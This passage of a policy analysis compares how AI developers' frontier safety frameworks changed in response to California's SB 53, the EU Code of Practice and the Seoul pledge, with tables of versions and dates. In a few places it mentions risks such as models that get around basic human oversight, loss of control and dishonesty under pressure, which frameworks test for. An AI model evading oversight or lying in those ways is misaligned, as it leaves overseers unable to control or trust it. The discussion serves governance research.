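The separation is only partial. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still face a penalty. OpenAI's compliance document also refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployments. The Attorney General might argue that this makes those details binding too, but no court has considered the question.

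A voluntary policy can also have some indirect force with European officials. As long as OpenAI's public policy states that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, the company would have trouble persuading the AI Office that the risk is acceptable without them.

Requiring each company to keep a single document would remove the confusion, but it might also lead companies to drop their stricter promises. Under SB 53, OpenAI could merge its two documents by deleting everything in the Preparedness Framework that the law does not require. A state that wanted to preserve those promises would have to write them into its own standards.

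## What Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others published

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised their existing frameworks, and Amazon appears to have left its own unchanged. None of them seems to have split its promises between a compliance document and a voluntary policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, though xAI may have one text for California and another for Europe.

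If a company keeps one document, every promise in it is enforceable in California, as long as that document is the company's SB 53 framework. Outsiders can't always tell whether it is, because the act requires a developer to publish a framework that describes ten matters but doesn't require the developer to label it as such or mention the law.

Outsiders also can't be sure which companies the act covers. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed its revenue threshold, but it has a compute threshold too, and developers often don't disclose their training compute.

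### Microsoft names three laws

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and said it stemmed from the Seoul pledge. (OpenAI later gave its own compliance document the same title.) Microsoft revised the framework a year after publishing it, and the change log links the update to the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft is the only developer known to have named the RAISE Act in a framework, and it did so before New York had finished amending the law.

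Microsoft now screens every model that falls under these laws, using benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier tests no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. It runs the screen four times between early training and release, and at least every six months.

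Under Microsoft's framework, a model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out its full capabilities and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model with a high or critical rating only after safeguards have lowered the rating to medium or low.

The screen also covers models that Microsoft trains further, including other companies' models, if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. If another company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, Microsoft would screen its own version once the extra training passed 10^25. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

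Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, as the Code requires of signatories, but it set no thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them. The Code calls for measurable tiers for both, so either Microsoft gave the AI Office more than it published or this part of its framework is unfinished.

Microsoft's commitment to stop is more definite. If the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until it can, with no exception for cases where competitors are less careful. Microsoft can drop this promise, as Anthropic dropped a similar one. Until it does, California's Attorney General could sue over a breach if SB 53 covers the company.

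### xAI moves from California's law to Europe's

xAI published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, it updated the text under a new title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI (2025) declared that the document complied with SB 53 and copied the act's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It also appended a disclosure about training data that a different Californian law requires.

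xAI turned its voluntary policy into its compliance document and kept at least some of the old text. One sentence about thresholds and procedures is nearly identical to one METR quoted from the earlier framework. Anthropic, by contrast, had written a separate document for SB 53 eleven days earlier.

xAI's December framework contains two numerical limits. One applies to a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions.

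xAI's other limit requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. This benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The honesty limit is lax, but both limits are numerical, so the Attorney General can measure compliance with them. xAI kept some discretion by calling it "conceivable" that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

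xAI (2026) issued another document with the same title, effective from 30 June. It credits the EU Code's safety and security chapter for its terminology and its choice of risks, and no longer mentions SB 53. Both numerical limits are gone. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" for each risk before it accepts the risk, but the public text doesn't list any tiers.

Other parts of the June text are firmer. xAI commits to proceed with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, as the Code requires. It will also do a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it has added harmful manipulation as a risk.

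xAI changed its position on cyberattacks most. In December it noted that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. Six months later it described frontier models as already able to give meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and running attacks. It now lists filters, monitoring and specific refusal training as safeguards.

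It is unclear whether the June document replaced the December one. If it did, xAI materially changed its SB 53 framework and had until about the end of July to publish a justification. The June text includes no change log. It would also be a weak description of xAI's thresholds, one of the ten matters the act requires a framework to address.

xAI may instead have written the June document for the EU and left the December one in force for California. This would fit its position as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter, and the missing tiers could be in a fuller version for the AI Office. But using the same title for both would be an odd way to keep them apart.

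Whether the December framework or the June document applies affects what California can enforce. A new xAI model that answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions would exceed the December limit, and releasing it could violate SB 53 if the December framework still applied. Under the June document, the Attorney General would have no published number to compare that rate with.

### Meta follows laws it does not name

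Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code does not affect its duties in California. Meta has adopted SB 53's compute threshold in its own framework, which now applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations and to some other models with dangerous capabilities.

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the EU published the Code. Meta still called it its "first iteration" and linked it to the Seoul pledge. On 7 April 2026, Meta issued version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Its change log omits version 1.1, going from February 2025 to April 2026.

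Meta names neither SB 53 nor the Code in the new version, but it follows SB 53 closely in several places:

- It counts later rounds of training towards the 10^26 threshold.
- It promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.
- It will explain redactions in its safety reports and justify changes to its framework.
- It describes machines acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase from the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

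Some passages also resemble the Code, which Meta refused to sign. Meta will review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that the company isn't following it. As the Code requires, the review covers both current models and the next 12 months. These similarities could help Meta with the European Commission, which expects non-signatories to explain how their measures compare with the Code's.

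Meta has no thresholds for harmful manipulation, or for radiological and nuclear weapons. It argues that the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is getting the materials, which a model can't supply. This is reasonable, but Meta would still have to persuade the Commission. It offers no comparable reason for leaving out manipulation.

Meta also separates responsibility for safety less than the Code recommends. Its Chief AI Officer both approves deployments and oversees the risk assessments, which a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out. An internal governance team and the board provide further checks.

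#### What happened to "Stop"

Meta also changed its response to models at its highest risk level, "critical". In version 1.1, it promised to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. The response is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue development only if safeguards bring the risk to "moderate or lower".

Both rules depend on whether the safeguards work, so they are more similar than those labels suggest. But Meta used to commit explicitly to stopping, and it now describes only the conditions for going ahead.

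Meta also broadened its main test for dangerous models. The test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, and is now mostly whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. A model that gave attackers major help might meet the new test even if they could have succeeded without it.

If version 1.1 was Meta's SB 53 framework from January, the promise to stop was legally binding for about three months. Meta could drop the promise by publishing the new version and a justification. The change log records the new wording but gives no reason for it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement published the next day, calls the new framework "more rigorous" but doesn't mention this change.

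#### How Meta tests its models

Under its new framework, Meta first tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with simple hacking challenges, giving it ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds within those attempts at least 75% of the time in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until it has gone through harder tests.

This screen is sensitive because a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt would solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 75% of the time. The harder tests include breaking into a network of several machines without setting off standard alarms.

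Meta also gives examples of test results it would accept before a release. On one set of questions about biological weapons, a model should refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, or 40% when testers use typical methods of bypassing its safeguards. Meta describes these figures as illustrative, so it's less clear than with xAI's December limits whether missing one would violate the framework.

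Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed this way. The model's 8 April announcement summarised the results, but Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, perhaps because that copy is a revision. If SB 53 covers a model, the report is due by the day of release.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July. Meta rated the model high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. In April, Meta had changed the label for the high risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

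### Google DeepMind adds a lower set of thresholds

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. In late July, 3.1 was still the latest version listed on the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is not presented as a compliance document. The only sign of SB 53 in it is a footnote linking to Anthropic's page about Anthropic's own compliance document. No separate Google framework for California is known. If none exists, version 3.0 presumably became Google's SB 53 framework in January, and version 3.1 replaced it in April.

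Google signed the Code, and the Code's influence is visible in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. That version has a section on "risk acceptance determination", a term xAI also uses in its June document, and describes monitoring models after they reach the market. Google DeepMind will review the framework each year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. Meta's wording on reviews is almost the same, although Meta did not sign the Code.

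Google DeepMind's main addition is the "tracked capability level", a threshold for harm that would be significant but not severe. The company already had "critical capability levels" for severe harm. It now has one lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models that might undermine human control.

Suppose a model gave people with modest resources enough help to make a small chemical attack more likely, but not a mass-casualty one. The model could reach the new level without reaching the critical one. Google DeepMind would have to add safeguards and judge the remaining risk acceptable before a general release. At the critical level, the company would also need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.

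The new threshold for human control covers models that can recognise their situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the danger from high-risk uses inside the company, such as using the model to build security systems or automate AI research. This approach to internal use is in one respect broader than the one in OpenAI's compliance document, because the safeguards may also address large-scale misuse. But for weapons and cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires this kind of risk decision only for external releases. It considers its background checks and access restrictions enough to stop employees from misusing the models.

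Google DeepMind also recommends stronger protection of model weights at the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The new standard adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not against the most capable states. The company may accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it decides that releasing the weights openly would do more good than harm.

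Google DeepMind is the only developer discussed here with a published threshold for harmful manipulation. It would apply to a model that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe, large-scale harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI have named this risk in their frameworks but have not published a threshold for it.

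The section on governance is much less informative. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in its analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new thresholds and security standard but called this section "thin". In its three sentences, Google says it has clearly assigned responsibility for managing risks but doesn't name any person or committee, whereas Meta identifies the officers who make the decisions.

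### Amazon, NVIDIA and smaller developers

Amazon wrote its Frontier Model Safety Framework to meet the Seoul pledge and published it for the Paris summit in February 2025. No later version is known. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) still tested one of Amazon's most capable reasoning models against that version. Amazon also relies on the framework in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary submission to the OECD.

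Amazon signed the whole Code, but its public framework covers fewer risks than the Code requires. METR lists the framework as covering weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not loss of control or harmful manipulation. Amazon may have given the AI Office a newer, unpublished document.

This explanation fits California less well, because SB 53 requires publication. The law requires a framework from Amazon only if the company has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. In that case, its 2025 framework would have to cover all ten matters, including how it responds to critical safety incidents and manages internal use.

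NVIDIA gives a clearer reason for not treating its document as a legal one. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models and describes how its existing risk process could apply to future ones. The document is marked "Applicable from August 2025", and there is no known later version. If NVIDIA began training a model large enough for SB 53 to apply, it would need to revisit the document.

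Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver also had frameworks on METR's December 2025 list, and no later versions of those are known either. G42's framework covers biological threats and cyberattacks, while Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. If Cohere, which signed the Code, supplied a model with systemic risk in the EU, it would need to give the AI Office a quite different framework from the one METR describes.

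### Mistral has no known public framework

The French developer Mistral AI signed both the Seoul pledge and the whole Code, but METR's December 2025 list included no framework from it. The list also had none from seven other companies that had made the pledge: IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai and 01.AI. Mistral is not known to have published a framework since then.

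This would not show that Mistral had broken the Code, which does not always require publication. Mistral could have given the AI Office a long and careful document without publishing it.

It might also not need a framework yet. It may have no models with systemic risk, or only ones that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. It has until August 2027 to comply for those older models. A newer model with systemic risk would rule out both explanations.

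If Mistral trained a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that the model had systemic risk, but training would have used too little compute to bring Mistral under SB 53. Neither regime would therefore clearly require Mistral to publish anything.

Signatories of the Seoul pledge, by contrast, promised to publish their frameworks. Mistral did not keep that promise, unless it published a framework that METR missed. Nobody enforces the pledge. The AI Office can't freely disclose what companies give it, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether Mistral has done everything the Code requires or none of it.

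### Versions and dates

The table lists documents dated between July 2025 and July 2026, and older ones where no newer version is known. Developers may have published others since. "Not established" marks uncertain details.

| Developer | Document | Date | Laws named | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025; no known later version | None known; cites the Seoul pledge | First publication |
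| **Anthropic** | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | SB 53 | Separate compliance document |
| **Anthropic** | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 | 24 February to 8 July 2026 | Not established | Revisions of a voluntary policy |
| **Google DeepMind** | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Not established | Revision |
| **Google DeepMind** | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None, apart from a link to Anthropic's SB 53 page | Revision |
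| **Meta** | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | None known; cites the Seoul pledge | Revision |
| **Meta** | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | 7 April 2026 | None | Revision under a new name |
| **Microsoft** | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | EU AI Act and Code, SB 53, RAISE Act | Revision |
| **Mistral AI** | No known public framework | – | – | – |
| **NVIDIA** | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | August 2025; no known later version | Not established | Not established |
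| **OpenAI** | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and EU Code | Separate compliance document |
| **xAI** | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| **xAI** | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | SB 53 | Revision under a new name |
| **xAI** | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | EU AI Act and Code | Revision, or a separate document for the EU |
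| **Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver** | One framework each | Before December 2025; no known later versions | Not established | Not established |

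## Which publications the deadlines caused, and how timing compares with the Seoul pledge

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all named a law in frameworks they published between December 2025 and June 2026, which is good evidence that the law shaped those documents. The evidence is weaker for Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. All seven companies already had a framework, or in xAI's case a draft, when the first legal duties began. No company is known to have written its first framework because of a law.

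Nine companies published their first frameworks less than ten months after the Seoul pledge. The pledge covered many companies that had no framework, while the laws mostly cover companies that already had one, so this doesn't mean a voluntary pledge is more effective than a statute.

### Four kinds of evidence

#### The developer names the law

The most direct evidence that legal requirements prompted a publication comes from OpenAI, which wrote that its compliance document meets the "baseline legal requirements" of several frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and the EU Code.

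A company can present text it already had as compliance with a new law. In December 2025, xAI declared that its framework complied with SB 53 and added the act's definition of catastrophic risk, but kept parts of its August version. SB 53 explains the declaration and the definition, but these additions don't show that xAI changed how it manages risk.

A company can also cite a law whose deadline is too far off to explain when it published. Microsoft cited New York's RAISE Act in February 2026, at least 307 days before the act takes effect, so SB 53 or the EU Code is a likelier reason for the timing. A company's failure to name a law is also weak evidence that the law had no influence, since Meta named none in April 2026 but repeated several of SB 53's terms.

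#### The date falls near a deadline

There are now so many legal dates that a document can easily land near one by accident. Five matter here:

- the Code's publication on 10 July 2025;
- the start of the EU duties on 2 August 2025;
- the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025;
- the start of SB 53 on 1 January 2026;
- the start of the Commission's power to fine developers on 2 August 2026.

If "near" means within 30 days, 211 of the 396 days from 1 July 2025 to 31 July 2026 are near one of these dates. A document published on a random day in that period would therefore have a 53% chance of being near one.

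The developers discussed so far issued sixteen dated documents in those thirteen months, counting each version of Anthropic's voluntary policy separately. By chance, eight or nine would fall near a legal date, but only seven did. Taken together, the dates give no sign that publications clustered around legal deadlines. The test also misses real effects, since three of the five documents in which a developer named a law as a reason fall outside the 30 days.

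The EU Code adds a further complication because its deadline for a framework depends on when each developer notifies the Commission. If a signatory's new model met the condition for systemic risk on 2 August 2025, the signatory had until 16 August to notify the Commission, until 13 September to confirm its framework, and until 19 September to submit it. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September, the next working day. The timing may well be a coincidence. Google is not known to have disclosed when it notified the Commission, and the Code sets no date for publication.

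#### The document contains material that only the law asks for

Some passages in OpenAI's document would make no sense without the laws. OpenAI counts its yearly reviews from the dates on which SB 53 and the Code took effect. It also makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes".

Similar wording is less reliable evidence, partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's measures to practices that companies already had. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". If a framework from 2026 resembles SB 53, both may have taken their wording from frameworks written in 2023 or 2024.

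Companies also seem to borrow wording from one another. In its June 2026 framework, xAI credited the Code for its terminology. But its description of harmful manipulation is the same as the one Google DeepMind published in April, and two consecutive sentences about accepting risk are identical to sentences OpenAI published 33 days earlier. In one of them, xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document lists such tiers and xAI's doesn't, so xAI may have copied the sentence without the part it refers to, though both companies could have used a common source.

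The Code may still be the reason xAI needed the text. But the shared sentences are not two independent signs of the Code's influence.

#### The document breaks the developer's rhythm

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, at intervals of 263, 230 and 207 days. The intervals have shortened slightly, but there was no sudden change that would suggest the EU duties or SB 53 affected the timing.

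This test is misleading for Anthropic's voluntary policy. METR's history of the policy lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and none in the next nine months. Anthropic then issued five versions in 134 days, starting 54 days after SB 53 took effect. Judged by timing alone, this would be the clearest case of a law prompting publication, but Anthropic deliberately keeps the policy separate from its SB 53 framework and attributed the February rewrite to competition.

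SB 53 might have had an indirect effect. Because Anthropic's legal commitments were in a separate document, it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing anything California enforces. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the timing.

Because SB 53 requires a review every year, it will also become harder to tell whether a company that revises its framework each winter is following its own habit or the law.

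### How strong each link is

In the table, a link is "strong" if the developer named the law as a reason for the document. It is "partial" if the developer did not give the law as a reason but included material that closely follows it. It is "weak" if the evidence is little more than a date, a change of pace or general similarities.

| Document | Date | Distance from a legal date | Main evidence | Link |
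|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta**, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | 19 days before the EU duties began | Date only; Meta cited the Seoul pledge | Weak |
| **xAI**, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | 18 days after the EU duties began | Date only; xAI already had a draft | Weak |
| **NVIDIA**, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | August 2025 | Same month as the start of the EU duties | Date only | Weak |
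| **Google DeepMind**, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 51 days after the EU duties began | Some steps resemble the Code's | Weak |
| **Anthropic**, Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | 13 days before SB 53 took effect | Names SB 53; a new, separate document | Strong |
| **xAI**, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | 2 days before SB 53 took effect | Names SB 53 and repeats its definition | Strong |
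| **Microsoft**, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | 31 to 58 days after SB 53 took effect | Change log links the update to three laws | Strong |
| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4 | 24 February to 8 July 2026 | From 54 days after SB 53 took effect to 25 days before EU fines became possible | Faster revision; Anthropic cited competition | Weak |
| **Meta**, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | 7 April 2026 | 96 days after SB 53 took effect | SB 53's compute threshold and phrases | Partial |
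| **Google DeepMind**, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 106 days after SB 53 took effect | Reviews and monitoring resemble the Code's | Partial |
| **OpenAI**, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | 147 days after SB 53 took effect; 66 days before EU fines became possible | Names SB 53 and the Code; a new, separate document | Strong |
| **xAI**, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | 33 days before EU fines became possible | Credits the Code for its terms and risks | Strong |

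A strong link means the law influenced the document, though the company may have published something without it. Microsoft's framework was a year old in February 2026, and the company might have revised it that winter anyway. But Anthropic would have had no reason to write a separate compliance document without SB 53.

#### Which deadline moved OpenAI

SB 53 and the Code clearly shaped OpenAI's compliance document, but why OpenAI published it when it did is uncertain. It appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect, so a rush to meet that date doesn't explain the timing. The prospect of EU fines from August is a better explanation. The document serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU, and its main sections follow the Code's order of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. However, the Code did not require OpenAI to publish that summary by August.

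OpenAI may also have wanted clearer wording. In February, the Midas Project accused it of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI replied that the wording at issue was "ambiguous", Nolan reported. Having to defend that wording under a new law would have given OpenAI a good reason to write another document for regulators.

OpenAI took 147 days to publish a framework written specifically to meet the legal requirement. Until May, it was probably relying on its Preparedness Framework.

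#### Meta's new model

Meta published version 2 of its framework 96 days after SB 53 took effect and one day before it announced Muse Spark, the first model it assessed under the new rules. The model's release probably influenced the timing more than SB 53 did, because Meta would have wanted the framework in place first.

SB 53 better explains some of the content. Besides adopting the compute threshold, Meta wrote that it was developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously and learn what the company had done about them. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. Meta might have adopted one of these measures without the law, but it is less likely to have adopted all of them.

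#### The revisions of summer 2025

None of the documents from July to September 2025 has more than a weak link to a law, and most have a better explanation.

xAI was finishing something it had started for Seoul. Its framework still carried the word "draft" in March 2025. xAI (2025) issued the August version without that label, 18 days after the EU duties began but more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

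Meta described version 1.1 as in line with the Seoul pledge and announced the same month that it would not sign the Code. NVIDIA's document applies from August 2025, but the company had published a framework by March, when METR listed one with the same title. NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code either.

Google DeepMind signed the Code, and version 3.0 of its framework is the most plausible case of the four. Its announcement described identifying risks systematically, analysing what models can do, and making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The Code has the same three steps in the same order. But risk managers in many industries work this way, and Google presented the update as a refinement of its own method. New models also gave every company a constant reason to revise its framework.

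### How many companies met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was due on 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The best record of who met it is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that included twelve companies with published frameworks in mid-March. All twelve had made the pledge. Some may have published in the weeks after the deadline, so at most twelve of the twenty signatories met it.

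| Position in mid-March 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the pledge | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Had published one since | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI (a draft) | 9 |
| Had published something else | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Had published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 6 |

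METR counted neither IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, nor Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Of the sixteen companies that made the pledge on the first day, ten (63%) had a framework by March, as did two of the four that joined later. Companies that already had a framework could join without extra work, so the pledge may not have caused all nine new documents. METR (2025) had found only the three older frameworks in its first comparison, in August 2024, so most of the growth came in the months before the Paris summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each tied their frameworks to the pledge.

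The Midas Project found lower compliance than METR because it checked whether companies had done what they promised, while METR counted documents. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project announced that most of the sixteen original companies had not fully kept the promise, according to a press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Meta and xAI along with Mistral, even though Meta had published a framework and xAI soon appeared on METR's list with a draft.

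In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies, and the same eight were missing. Companies that had missed the Seoul deadline had little reason to catch up once it had passed. No company had joined the public list since the EU duties began in August.

Records differ on whether Zhipu.ai, also called Z.ai, has published a framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded in November that the company had published one and was still carrying it out. METR did not list one a month later. The two organisations may have applied different standards to the same material. Counting Zhipu.ai would bring the total to thirteen out of twenty.

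### How much time companies had, and how much they used

| Rule | Starting point | Deadline | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul pledge** | Announcement, 21 May 2024 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 265 |
| **EU AI Act** | Entry into force, 1 August 2024 | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 366 |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Publication, 10 July 2025 | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 23 |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Publication, 10 July 2025 | Fines possible, 2 August 2026 | 388 |
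| **SB 53** | Signing, 29 September 2025 | In force, 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| **RAISE Act, as amended** | Signing, 27 March 2026 | In force, 1 January 2027 | 280 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signing, 6 July 2026 | Most provisions in force, 1 January 2027 | 179 |

The Seoul pledge gave companies about nine months, nearly three times as long as SB 53. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (October 2025), a note to the law firm's clients, warned that the new requirements called for "prompt attention". It also listed steps to take before January.

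Companies had more than 94 days' warning, though. Senator Wiener had presented the bill's transparency duties in July 2025, almost six months before they took effect. A careful company could have started drafting then, although Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and might have vetoed this one too. Three months is a short time to write a first framework but a reasonable time to adapt an existing one. California could set such a tight schedule because the companies it expected to cover had already done most of the work.

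The EU's figures are even further apart. Companies had a year's notice of the AI Act's duties but only 23 days between the final Code and the date those duties began. The Commission could not fine anyone until a year after that date.

Whatever the schedule, companies tended to publish near the end of it:

- Meta published its first framework on day 258 of the 265 that the Seoul pledge allowed, and Google DeepMind published its second version on day 259.
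- Anthropic published its compliance document on day 81 of SB 53's 94, and xAI published its December framework on day 92.
- OpenAI published its compliance document on day 322 of the 388 between the Code's publication and the first possible fines. xAI published its June framework on day 355.

Six documents are too few to establish a firm rule, and OpenAI and xAI may have given the AI Office something earlier. Still, Meta and Google published just as close to a deadline with no penalty as xAI did to one that carried a fine of up to $1 million. A fixed date may matter about as much as a penalty, at least for large companies that intend to comply and want credit for it. The date had much less effect on the eight companies that missed it, and a penalty might have led them to meet it.

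### Why the two success rates cannot simply be compared

A figure for the laws to compare with the pledge's 60% is hard to find, partly because nobody has published a list of the companies SB 53 covers. Some developers may be unsure whether it covers them. In July 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) was still advising companies to work out whether it applied to them.

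The seven companies most likely to be covered by SB 53 are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If the act covers only these seven, every covered company had a published framework when it took effect. All seven also had one in March 2025, before any of the legal duties applied. By this simple measure, the Seoul pledge looks worse than the act because it also included thirteen other companies, only five of which (38%) had published frameworks.

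The Code has a similar problem. Nine companies from the Seoul group have signed its safety and security chapter, and seven of them were on METR's list before the Code existed. The other two, IBM and Mistral, could have complied fully with the Code since then without appearing on any public list, because the Code, unlike the pledge, doesn't always require publication.

The pledge and the laws also overlapped in time, so frameworks credited to one may be partly due to the other. The AI Act was already in force when companies wrote their frameworks for Paris, and the EU duties were due to begin 173 days after the summit. Companies that sold models in Europe, such as Amazon and Microsoft, could expect to need a similar document by August. Some of the frameworks that appear to show the pledge's success may therefore have been early preparation for the law. Conversely, xAI's August 2025 framework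 may look like a response to the law because it came after the EU duties began, but it completed a document that was overdue under the pledge.

Finally, a count of documents doesn't show how thorough or binding each one is. METR counted a thin draft that xAI could abandon at any time the same as a policy Anthropic had been revising since 2023. Developers covered by SB 53 are legally required to follow their frameworks, even thin ones.

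### Whether any law produced a first framework

The public record suggests that the laws mainly led to revisions and compliance documents. METR's list did not grow between March and December 2025. Of the sixteen dated documents since July 2025, two are new compliance documents from companies with older policies, and the other fourteen are updates to frameworks that already existed, at least in draft. All five documents with a strong link to a law came from companies that had published something by March 2025.

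METR's count comes from its December comparison, so it doesn't cover what happened after SB 53 took effect. It also leaves out the documents Anthropic and xAI published later that month, because METR used Anthropic's earlier voluntary policy and xAI's August framework. No company is known to have published its first framework in 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the count for all twenty companies.

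The best argument against the claim is that companies' first frameworks are the ones most likely to be unpublished. A company that already had a framework for Seoul would probably publish its revision, but one writing a framework only because the Code requires it might give it only to the AI Office. Mistral is the obvious candidate. If it has given the AI Office a framework, the Code would explain that document much better than the Seoul pledge, which Mistral had apparently ignored. The AI Office could have several such frameworks that are missing from METR's list.

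This objection is serious because it makes the lack of public first frameworks weak evidence about the EU. It applies less to California because SB 53 requires publication. A newly covered company that followed the act would post its framework on its website, where groups such as METR could find it.

A second objection is that the laws prompted companies to write their first frameworks before the laws applied. On this view, the nine new documents of 2024 and early 2025 were partly a response to the AI Act, which developers could see coming. That is plausible for the largest companies with European customers, but less so for Naver and G42, neither of which has signed the Code. The companies that gave reasons at the time, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, cited the Seoul pledge.

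Anthropic and OpenAI had both been publishing thresholds and safeguards since 2023, so the laws mostly changed the legal status of those promises rather than introducing the practice. The companies' compliance documents could also be called first frameworks, since each was the company's first written to be legally binding, but that depends on how "first framework" is defined.

The laws may also have stopped some companies from withdrawing their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, so another company could plausibly have quietly withdrawn a whole framework once the Seoul summit was forgotten. A large developer covered by SB 53 can't do that without risking a fine. A count of new publications doesn't include this effect, which might be larger than any in the table.

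The claim therefore holds for published documents but is unresolved for those that only the AI Office has seen. The AI Office could settle much of the question without revealing trade secrets by announcing how many signatories have given it a framework and how many of those had never published one. In California, the clearest test will come when a large company with no framework first trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

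## Whether required frameworks are stronger than voluntary ones

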